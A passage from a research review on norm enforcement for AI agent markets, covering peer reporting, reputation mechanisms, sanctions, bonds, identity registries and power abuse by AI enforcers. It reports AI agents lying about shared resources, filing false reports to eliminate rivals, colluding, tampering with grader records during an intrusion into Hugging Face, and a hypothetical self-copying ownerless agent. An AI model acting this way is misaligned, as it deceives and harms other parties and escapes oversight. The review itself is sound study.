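| King with announcements | Also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 |

Kings that emptied the pool early also hurt themselves. An agent earned a third of a token for each dollar it took and a quarter for each dollar left in the pool. If the other three agents take $12 each from a full pool, $84 remains. A king that takes all of it earns 28 tokens and then nothing for the rest of the game. A king that takes only $24 earns 23 tokens, and the pool refills to $120 for the next round.

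GPT-4o-mini kings nevertheless took 96% of what was left, on average, and the pool never survived past the first round. In a separate test, the same model almost always recognized that restraint earns more over several rounds, but it did not apply this as king. Poor judgement may therefore explain its behavior as well as greed. The word "king" does not seem to be responsible, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o behaved almost the same when Borah replaced the role names with letters.

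Some models did hold back. The pool lasted in all five runs with GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash as king, and in three with DeepSeek-V3.2. But when the king could also make announcements, Gemini stopped holding back and the pool collapsed in every run.

Among the six models Borah examined for honesty, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated it, which would encourage the others to take less. The instructions allowed kings to make false announcements. These did not significantly shorten the life of the pool, but they helped kings take a larger share of it.

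Limiting what the powerful agent could take protected the pool much better than relying on its restraint. In the same six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With GPT-5, it lasted all 12 rounds under a boss and only 3.8 under a king. The managers in Seyedin and colleagues' game had a similar limit, because their fines destroyed tokens and the managers could not keep them. None of these experiments let an agent both fine others and keep the proceeds, the arrangement that would most tempt it to punish innocent agents.

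Good conduct in a short game may also be weak evidence of how a permanent enforcer would behave. GPT-4o kings, who knew how many rounds remained, took about $15 a round for 11 rounds and then about $75 in the last, explaining that they no longer needed to preserve the pool. Without a known end, such an agent might hold back indefinitely, or it might wait until a single bribe or seizure was worth more than keeping the post. Games of 12 or 20 rounds are too short to show which. Members also could not leave, so these games did not test whether the risk of losing members would restrain an enforcer.

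## Can peers report violations and a central judge decide them?

An enforcer can only punish violations it knows about. In Seyedin and colleagues' game the manager saw every contribution, but the operator of a large market would have to inspect everything its agents write, sell and promise. Instead, agents can report one another, and a central body can check the reports and decide on any penalty. In fifteenth-century Castellón, where enforcement was divided this way, farmers brought roughly a third of the cases and officials imposed the fines.

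Having peers report violations and a central body judge them is attractive because a supplier knows before anyone else that its customer hasn't paid. Filing a report also costs an agent very little, whereas a peer punisher gives up part of its own earnings. Peers can't fine a contributor out of spite or pile several fines on one free rider, because only the central body can impose penalties. The central body also has fewer checks to make. With 64 agents and 15 rounds, inspecting every agent in every round would take 960 checks, while a body that waits for reports only has to check accused agents.

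### Who bothers to report?

One agent's information can benefit many others. In the networks Vaid studied, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. This brings back the free-rider problem, because an agent that reports nothing still benefits from other agents' reports.

If a single report is enough, the problem is a volunteer's dilemma, like the tax in Hilbe and colleagues' model. Suppose each of *n* agents gains *b* when the central body removes an offender, and filing a report costs *c*. If every agent reports with probability *p*, an agent is indifferent between reporting and staying silent when

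*b* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*

The left side is the expected loss from staying silent, which is *b* times the chance that none of the others reports. The chance that nobody reports is then *c*/*b* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If reporting costs a tenth of what each agent gains, the chance that a given agent reports is 90% in a group of two, 44% in a group of five and 11% in a group of twenty. The chance that nobody reports rises from 1% to 6% and then 9%, but it never exceeds 10%, the ratio of cost to benefit. So when reporting costs little relative to the benefit, free riding seldom leaves a violation unreported, provided that each agent gains something from the offender's removal. Goeree, Holt and Smith confirmed in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that people volunteer less often in larger groups.

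Much of the harm that people risk by reporting comes from how others treat them. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, had 192 students play a game in groups of two or three. Each could overstate a randomly drawn income and be paid the higher amount. If any member reported the group, it was inspected, and everyone who had lied paid a fine of three times the amount they had added. An honest member neither paid nor earned anything by reporting.

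When the computer assigned people to groups, those who saw a lie reported it 32% of the time, which was enough to get 56% of lies punished. When members could veto newcomers, the reporting rate fell to 17% and only 24% of lies led to a fine. Members vetoed candidates 70% of the time if the candidates had reported someone, and 48% of the time if they had not. Even members who had never lied were more likely to veto candidates who had reported someone.

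AI agents can only shun a reporter if they find out who it was. Whether an agent is willing to report seems to depend mostly on the model it runs on. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of agents coding tasks that no honest program could pass, and had a scripted teammate announce in the team chat that it had cheated. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the teammate in 87–97% of their final reports, compared with 0–20% for the other five models. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat did not significantly change how often they told the user (31% against 29% over all models).

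The two Claude models never cheated, while the other five cheated in 77–100% of cases after the teammate's announcement. Most of those five models' agents would therefore have been reporting something they had also done. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never opened the message. In a market that mixes models, a few developers' agents might therefore do most of the reporting. But agents seem more willing to inform an authority than to confront a peer. Nearly all the Claude Opus agents reported the cheating to the user, but only two replied to the cheating teammate in the chat.

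An authority can also push members to report. In an experiment with people, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent and plain instructions to report all increased reporting. Fines had the largest effect. People were also more likely to report misconduct that hurt them than misconduct that left them unaffected or made them richer.

Rewards are less dependable than this suggests. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees to report co-workers' absences to the government. Offering payment lowered the reporting rate to 10%. When employees knew that their reports would go no further, 12% reported with payment and 6% without it, which suggests that they disliked being paid to harm a colleague. Whether AI agents have similar scruples is unknown, and an agent without them might report everyone to collect a reward.

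### False reports as a weapon

Too many reports can be as harmful as too few. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley tested reporting in three simulated settings where agents compete.

| Setting | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Posts an advertisement for its product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who likes its post best | Meta's advertising policies |
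| Chatbots | Answers the same request as one rival | One point if more of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's policies |
| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The fish it catches | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Simulations lasted up to 15 rounds. Every agent knew the rules and could report any other agent. An agent that the mechanism removed earned nothing from then on. The instructions described reporting as every agent's responsibility, but agents in early chatbot trials rarely reported obvious violations until the researchers added a reminder to each round.

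Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors, which the researchers created in two ways. They fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. They prompted others with either an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that they could get rivals removed, or a direct instruction to use reports to get rivals removed.

The simplest mechanism removes every agent that anyone reports. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents, and the mechanism removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as violators. One bad agent planned to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reports. The same happened with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B, and agents fine-tuned on more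 of the bad data filed more false reports.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what a bad agent gains from having another agent removed. An advertiser gains votes when any rival is removed, whether or not the rival obeyed the rules. In the fishery, removing an offender helps more because offenders take more fish. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can take about 11 each indefinitely. An agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of the regrowth, and removing it saves about nine times as many fish as removing a restrained agent.

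This incentive did little to restrain the prompted agents. In the fishery, those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports that the mechanism removed most agents within three rounds.

Ordinary sellers are more like the advertisers than the fishers, since each gains when any competitor leaves. Andon Labs' vending-machine test showed a hint of this when Sol asked management to penalize its competitor Opus. In rare cases, Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents also asked others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor to gain leverage over it.

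### Making false reports less useful

The mechanism called Checked uses a small language model to judge each report before acting on it. The judge reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the mechanism removes the agent if the judge finds a clear violation. But a false reporter loses nothing when the judge rejects its report, and can file another in the next round.

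Backfire, the third mechanism, removes the reporter whenever the judge rejects a report, so it treats an honest mistake the same as a deliberate lie.

The remaining two mechanisms give each agent a reputation based on its past reports. In RepVote, an agent's reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the judge has upheld and *f* is the number that the judge has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, or 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent, and the judge looks at the case only when that score reaches 0.67. The score then returns to zero, and the reputations of everyone who contributed to it go up or down. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

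An agent with two upheld and two rejected reports has a reputation of 4/7, or 0.57. Its next report wouldn't trigger a check alone, but two reports of that weight would. The weakness of this rule is that an agent can regain lost credibility. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation returns to 0.67 each time, however long it goes on.

EscRepVote makes each rejected report count for more than the one before:

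(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

With *k* = 3, the first rejected report counts as 3 and the second as 6. The agent with two upheld and two rejected reports then has a reputation of 4/14, or 0.29, and it takes three reports of that weight to trigger a check. To get back to 0.67, the agent needs 18 upheld reports in total, compared with four under RepVote.

The difference grows with time. If an agent files 300 reports and never lets its reputation fall below 0.67, at most 100 of them can be false under RepVote and at most nine under EscRepVote.

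But escalation eventually silences honest agents too. An agent whose reports the judge rejects 5% of the time falls permanently below 0.67 after a little over 100 reports, even if all its mistakes are innocent. The simulations were too short for this to matter much. A permanent market would probably have to let old mistakes expire, which would also clear the records of liars who wait long enough.

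### Accuracy and the price of checking

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how many violators it removed for a given number of rule-abiding agents removed by mistake. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for two of the four kinds of bad agent, averaged over eight runs of each configuration.

| Mechanism | Advertising, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
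|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best in all three settings against agents told to abuse reports, because it removed every agent that the judge caught lying. With fine-tuned bad agents in the chatbot setting, it did worse than chance. Good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports, and the judge sometimes rejected accurate ones. Either error removed a good agent, which the penalty for false reports was supposed to prevent.

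EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, and never scored below 1.77. An operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to prefer it. But it isn't always worth the extra effort. When the prompt told bad agents only to win, Checked did best in both the advertising (3.38) and chatbot (5.07) settings.

The scores are also noisy. In a separate test with four runs, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against fine-tuned agents in the advertising setting, compared with 2.76 in the table. In one chatbot condition, the score varied between 3.13 and 6.61 as *k* changed, with no clear pattern, which the researchers attribute to chance. Backfire's change from 0.72 to 6.83 is probably real, but a difference of a few tenths between two mechanisms may be noise.

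Reputation can reduce the computing needed for checking, because the judge can ignore lone reports from agents with a poor record. EscRepVote used less of the judge's computing than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations. The largest reduction was 37%, with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting. But in the advertising setting with agents told to abuse reports, EscRepVote used 71% more, perhaps because more agents survived to file reports.

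A human judge who sees many false reports may also stop taking any reports seriously. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran an experiment with 600 people in which an employer could profit by breaking a rule, an employee could report the violation, and a prosecutor decided whether to pay for an investigation.

In one version, any report protected the employee from dismissal. Employees became more willing to report real misconduct, but unproductive employees, who had most reason to fear dismissal, also reported employers who had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors responded to fewer reports, and misconduct did not fall as the researchers had predicted. When employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed their report, there were far fewer unfounded reports and less misconduct. A reputation score addresses the same problem by letting the judge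 discount particular reporters instead of all of them.

### A weak judge and reporters who act alone

Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the judge in their simulations because running a large one on every report would cost too much. A central judge can misread the evidence, just as a single enforcer with a faulty display can, and the agents in these simulations could not appeal. A stronger judge should help Backfire most, since that mechanism punishes reporters for the judge's errors. The judge also reads the reporter's reason, so a clever agent could write one to mislead it. The researchers did not test this attack.

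The agents and the judge also worked from the same short list of written rules. Real disputes are often about what a rule means or whether it should be enforced, as with the price-fixing agreement between the vending machines. A reporter who honestly interprets a vague rule differently from the judge loses reputation, just as a reporter who lies does.

The calculations about false reports assume that each reporter acts alone and files a fixed mix of true and false reports. A group of liars could do more harm because suspicion scores add up. Two agents whose reputations have fallen to 0.35 can still trigger a check together, and every check gives the judge another chance to remove an innocent agent by mistake. The agents in the simulations also couldn't return under a new name. Doing so would immediately restore a liar's reputation to 0.67.

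Colluding agents can also protect one another by keeping quiet, and reputation scores can't detect missing reports. Asking agents directly may work better than waiting for them to report. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to accept or reject each other's work. Agents with a history of collusion accepted their partner's work without having received any evidence in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history. But when an auditor then asked whether the partner had sent its full log, none of them covered for the partner.

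Ye and Steinhardt suggest a similar rule for markets, under which each agent must review another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds to stay in the market. This would reduce free riding, because agents that stayed silent would lose their place. It would also make it harder to use reports against competitors, since agents could no longer choose whom to accuse, although a randomly chosen agent may still be a competitor. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would review honestly when a false answer could remove a rival.

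## Who could sanction an AI agent, and who would bear the penalty?

In the experiments with AI agents, fines reduced the offender's tokens or profits, and the offender could not leave and return under a new name. In an open market, an agent may own nothing, may not change its behavior after a fine, and may return under another name. To be effective, a sanction on such an agent has to remove it, change the model it runs on, or cost its principal or the model's developer money.

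### What each kind of sanction needs

Removing an agent can protect a market even if it has no effect on the agent's later conduct. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for AI agents that edit a shared knowledge base, distinguishes deterrence from containment. Some agents keep no memory between sessions, so the threat of suspension may not deter them, but suspending them still limits the damage. Limiting how often an agent may act also helps contain damage, because agents can otherwise produce harmful contributions in bulk with almost no effort. The proposal also lets agents and their operators look up any penalties in force, so an agent that kept no record of a warning can find it again.

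An agent that works towards a goal over a longer period may respond to the threat of a penalty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a penalty deters an agent, even one without feelings or respect for the law, if it sets back the agent's goal and the agent learns of it while working. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market fit this description, since they colluded less when fines were enforced. But the Qwen models in Teo's game contributed less when other agents could fine them, so a market operator cannot assume that fines will deter agents.

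Only someone who controls a model can retrain it. If the developer retrains it, the change also affects principals whose agents broke no rule, but it does not reach copies that people run themselves. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that anyone can download and modify an "open-weight" model.

A financial penalty works best on whoever could have prevented the offence. The user decides how much an agent may spend and which decisions need approval, while the developer decides how the model is trained. Suppose a flaw in one model leads 100,000 users' agents to overcharge one customer each by $20, and a court makes each user repay the money. Few users would have much reason to investigate over $20. The developer could fix the flaw for everyone, and would have a strong reason to do so if it had to repay the full $2 million.

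All these sanctions depend on knowing who acted. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean linking an act to the person or firm behind it, which is enough to make a principal pay. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with its own goals. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, an enforcer has to punish both. Copies of one model that work towards the same goal may be like the twins in the second case, in which case removing one copy would not deter the rest.

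### Returning under a new name

*Tempting the Agent* models when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. A good reputation brings in business, which increases both the income an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal. The model also allows for a bond, which is money that the agent posts in advance and forfeits if it cheats. (Blockchain markets call the bond a stake and the forfeit "slashing".) In simplified notation, the agent's earnings in one period are

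Cheating: (θ − *b*)*v* − *R*

Honesty: *fv* − *abv* − the cost of good service

Here *v* is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent, *f* is the agent's fee per dollar, and θ is the share of that business the agent could steal. The bond is a share *b* of the same business, each dollar tied up in the bond costs *a* per period, and *R* is the cost of starting again after cheating.

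Suppose customers entrust an agent with $10,000 each period. The agent earns a 5% fee, but it could steal half the money and start again for $100. Without a bond, and ignoring the cost of good service, the agent can earn $500 a period by being honest or $4,900 at once by cheating. If it then needs three periods without income to rebuild its business, it gives up $2,000 in honest earnings over four periods, including the one in which it cheats, so cheating pays. Cheating stops paying only if rebuilding takes about nine periods.

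A bond can close this gap. If tying up money costs 1% a period and rebuilding takes three periods, a bond of a little over $3,000 makes honesty the better choice and costs an honest agent about $30 a period. If tying up money costs 4%, the bond must be about $3,450 and costs $138 a period, more than a quarter of the agent's income. A market could instead make re-entry harder by giving newcomers very little business, but this would also hurt honest newcomers.

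New names are easy to get on today's open agent markets. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a public ledger that no single company controls. It gives each agent a lasting entry and lets customers rate the agent, but the entry need not name any person or firm. By October 2026, blockchain markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

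One operator can praise its own agent while posing as many customers, which is known as a Sybil attack. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ratings under ERC-8004, explains that the standard stops owners from rating their agents under the same identity, but owners can get round this by funding a new account. When the study removed ratings that appeared to come from such accounts, many agents had no valid ratings left. *Anduin* (2026) puts the cost of manipulating the median reputation in active agent marketplaces at $0.0027.

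Banning one agent does little to penalize an owner who has many others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, cites security researchers who could trace the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 agents each.

### Who can penalize an agent today?

The simplest sanction is for other agents to refuse to deal with an offender, which needs no central authority. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy, limit how much their own agents may risk with them, and decide in advance when to stop dealing with them. But bad ratings can be as unreliable as good ones. *AgentValve* warns of hostile buyers who deliberately give honest agents negative feedback.

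A marketplace can do more, because it controls access and often holds the money. It can suspend an agent, delay payments so that principals have time to object, and settle disputes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a firm authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent does not check its limit again and agrees to a price above the new one. The firm cannot cancel a deal with another company on its own, so its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

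Some designs automate these powers. ERC-8183, a related blockchain standard, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. *SYLVA* (2026) proposes a market that tests a random 5–10% of work and has three other agents repeat a job if the customer rejects the result. An agent whose work proves faulty loses part of its bond, and the system deactivates the agent once its remaining bond is too small.

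However, a marketplace has power only over the agents on its own platform. It can issue identities to them, but Reid and colleagues point out that it has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control. Agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

Payment companies can act across many marketplaces. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets Commonwealth Bank debit cardholders and Westpac credit cardholders authorize an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all tell that an agent made the purchase. If the cardholder's bank blocks the agent or bills for its purchases, this affects a customer the bank has already identified. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

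Agents can avoid the card networks, though. *AgentValve* reports that x402, which lets software pay over the web in digital currency, processed more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people can open cryptocurrency accounts and send money without registration or identification, and that nobody can reverse a payment. They add that cryptocurrency is still little used for payments generally, so banks and card companies may be able to police most ordinary shopping by agents for now.

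A registry could make a penalty follow an agent from one market to the next. On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service. The project aims to do for agents what the domain name system does for websites, so that people can trace an agent to whoever launched it (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*).

In August, Reid and colleagues found that no widely trusted body issued identities to agents, and that issuers had no reliable way to tell everyone who might check an identity that it had been withdrawn. Existing decentralized systems instead let identities expire quickly, which works badly for long-running agents.

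Courts can take money and order firms to change their conduct, but they need a defendant. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and nobody can put one in jail, so the law traces an AI system's acts to people and companies, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, for example, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline.

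It is often unclear which person or company is liable for an AI agent's actions. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. A principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority that the agent had or appeared to have. Both limits are hard to apply if the instruction was to go and make a million dollars.

Legislators have not settled who is liable for an AI agent's actions. *Deliberative Curation* reads the EU's AI Act as making whoever deploys an AI system responsible for its behaviour, however autonomous it is. But the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls to fill the resulting gaps. In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according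 to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Lopez writes that the agents were trying to do well on a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible, and that they tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader.

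OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy presented a bill that would make companies liable when their agents break into other people's systems.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

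OpenAI has therefore borne the cost of its own response, but the lawsuit is only weeks old and no court has yet made the company pay a penalty. Even if California wins, the remedies Boone describes might not compensate Hugging Face.

Nobody could usefully sanction the agents themselves. They were taking a test rather than trading, so they had no customers to lose and no marketplace to be expelled from. Stopping all 700 would not have changed the model they ran on. Only OpenAI could change the model, so the state has to work through the company.

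California also depends on OpenAI for information. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state had already used subpoenas and considered the answers inadequate. A marketplace or payment company would have had even less power to demand answers.

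For Lopez, the case shows that corporate liability can work, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and California knew whom to sue.

### Who should hold the power?

Cases are harder when the owner is anonymous, abroad or out of money. Hadfield and Koh make a strong case for public legal institutions by observing that private enforcement already relies on them. A credit rating agency could not operate unless the law established who people and firms are. States have long created such identities, as when China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to help it collect taxes. Firms today have to register before they can sue or be sued.

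A state could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or firm that answers for everything the agent does. Hadfield and Koh think this would probably need new liability rules, because existing rules limit responsibility for unforeseeable acts. States could also license agents for work in areas such as law and finance. Someone would then have to decide how long offences stay on an agent's record.

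Another option is to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues develop this idea as the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate that identifies the company and therefore its owners.

They argue that holding only principals liable would be like holding Walmart responsible for an employee's rampage but never the employee. The employee knows the plan and can abandon it, whereas the employer may have no warning. An A-corp that paid damages would have less money for computing power, which agents need whatever their goals are. Its agents would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to keep badly behaved agents away from the company's accounts. But this would not work if the company's owners put in very little money, because a court would have almost nothing to seize.

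Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people can supervise agents in real time, and they put more emphasis on designing the market itself. They compare agent markets to high-frequency trading, which many blame for the "flash crash" of 2010. They suggest several layers of protection. Automatic guardrails would operate inside the market, agents might trade in their own currency, and people could oversee the exchange of that currency for ordinary money. Legislation would support these technical limits.

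Such a market can limit harm before anyone has worked out who is at fault, but agents may also trade outside it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how well an agent economy is separated from the human one, so keeping them separate requires many parties to cooperate.

If no one can oversee every market, several independent authorities may have to share the work, an arrangement called polycentric governance. In the version that Reid and colleagues describe, agents voluntarily adopt common standards and use shared identity and reputation systems to find and check one another. Firms can start without a worldwide regulator by letting their agents deal only with partners that have joined. Having several authorities also means that the failure of one registry need not leave everyone unprotected.

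Joining is voluntary, which is a weakness because agents without a verified identity can still change their names. Language models that summarize reputations also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. When Reid and colleagues wrote, no reputation system in use could deal with this bias or with Sybil attacks.

A bond reduces the need to find anyone after the harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) presents a proposal by Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming. Alston begins with harms that lawsuits cannot address. Sometimes nobody can identify the principal or collect money from them. In other cases, many agents take actions that are harmless individually but cause damage in combination.

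Under the proposal, an agent would need a bond to get a credential to trade. The marketplace would hold the money, and the agent would forfeit it automatically if certain events occurred. A ban would apply to the same credential. The scheme would also cover outsiders harmed by the combined activity of many agents. Blockchain networks and some high-volume commercial marketplaces already use similar arrangements.

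Alston argues that a bond also deters better than a lawsuit, because the loss is immediate, follows a precise rule and comes out of money the agent controls. Suppose an agent can steal $5,000 and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of recovering it in court. The agent then loses $500 on average for each theft. If it forfeited a $5,000 bond each time, it would gain nothing.

Precise rules also encourage evasion. An agent that knows which acts forfeit the bond can look for harmful acts that don't, or decide that the loss is worth it. Alston therefore declines to propose an "optimal" bond and leaves room for human discretion, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog.

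Bonds look like the best remedy when nobody can find an agent's principal, but ordinary liability is simpler when a solvent owner is known. A bond protects people only if agents cannot trade without one. A marketplace might lose business if it required bonds and its competitors did not, so governments or the largest payment companies would probably have to impose the requirement. This supports Hadfield and Koh's view that private enforcement needs a public foundation. Whoever held the bonds would also need supervision.

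An agent with no owner would defeat most of these schemes. Lopez imagines one that has moved money into a digital wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has documented such an agent, but that existing technology would allow one. There would be no owner to sue and perhaps no bond to forfeit. Reid and colleagues warn that no authority could shut down every copy once the agent had spread. Other agents could still refuse to trade with it, and companies that rent out computing power could switch off the copies they found.

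## How could those who sanction AI agents be held to account?

A marketplace that can suspend an agent or keep its bond can do so without good cause. The agent's simplest protection is to leave, as members of Sigmund and colleagues' punishment fund would if its fee rose too high. But the threat of leaving restrains an enforcer only if the enforcer would lose something when a member left.

### When does the threat of leaving work?

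Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model groups of agents that hand their decisions to one member, called the centre. Each group pays a fixed cost κ every round, which its *m* members (including the centre) share equally, so belonging to a large group is cheaper. Everyone except the centre also loses ℓ a round by giving up control. An agent on its own pays the whole of κ. Joining a group with an honest centre is therefore worthwhile if

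κ/*m* + ℓ ≤ κ, or *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

The centre can abuse a member by taking *d* from it every round. An unjustified fine that the centre keeps would be one example. The member has to stay for *L* rounds and then leaves with probability α. After that, the centre pays κ/(*m* − 1) a round instead of κ/*m*, a difference of κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. This difference shrinks quickly as the group grows, so the centre of a large group has little to fear from one departure. The game continues after each round with probability δ, and nobody replaces the member who left. Honesty then pays at least as well as abuse if

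α δᴸ κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d* (1 − δᴸ)

The paper sets κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, and assumes that abused members always leave (α = 1). The first condition gives a minimum size of 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. The upper limit depends on whether the centre gains from abuse. Abusing one member brings it an average total of 1.96 over the five rounds. In a group of seven, the centre then loses 1/42 a round from that member's departure, or 2.26 over the rest of the game, which is more than it gained. In a group of eight, it loses only 1/56 a round, or 1.70 in total, so it gains from abuse. Groups of three to seven are therefore worth joining and safe from a self-interested centre, and 30 agents would need at least five centres.

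If abused members leave only half the time, the expected loss in a group of seven falls to 1.13 and the upper limit drops to five. Locking members in for longer also lowers the limit, from 16 if they can leave after every round to three if they must wait 20 rounds. A marketplace that takes months to return a bond, or stops traders from taking their ratings elsewhere, would weaken the threat of leaving in much the same way.

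Members of a larger group could protect one another by leaving together. But in a group of 30, assuming the same figures, 12 members would have to leave to make abusing one of them unprofitable. Eleven of the 12 would be leaving to protect someone else, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem.

The upper limit also depends on how the centre benefits from its members. In the model, honest centres gain from members only by sharing costs with them, whereas many real marketplaces earn a commission from each trader. With the paper's values, a commission of about 0.021 per member per round would make abusing one member unprofitable in a group of any size. A large marketplace may therefore lose more from abuse than a centre in the model would, if it cannot easily replace the traders who leave.

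### What AI centres did with their power

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then let 30 agents form groups under these rules. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models in the study. Five simulations began with one agent in charge of all the others, and five began with every agent on its own. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, abused members had to leave their centre, and free agents could volunteer to run a new group.

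| | One centre at the start | No centre at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3–7 members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Members' rounds in which the centre abused them, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gain from sharing costs | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres of the predicted size coexisted at some point in all ten simulations, and in 117 of the 200 periods. But the groups never settled. Low costs attracted agents to large groups, some of which grew to 14 members. Centres then abused their members, the members left, and new groups formed.

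Centres took nearly all the gain. A share above 100% means that the other members together did worse than they would have alone. An abused member always does worse, because it loses 0.6 by giving up control and 0.4 to the centre, which add up to the full cost of acting alone, and it still bears its share of the group's cost.

The researchers also showed GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the situations that Luna had faced. Both models volunteered to lead in more than 96% of cases, but as centre, Sol chose to start abusing at least one more member in 41.8% of 1,988 situations, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where a centre should in theory do better by being honest, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna.

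In 440 situations, Sol chose abuse and Luna did not, and their written explanations suggest a reason. Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol more often predicted that returning members or newcomers would replace them. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice. Sol's choices also had no effect on the simulations, so nobody knows whether groups run by Sol would have recovered their members.

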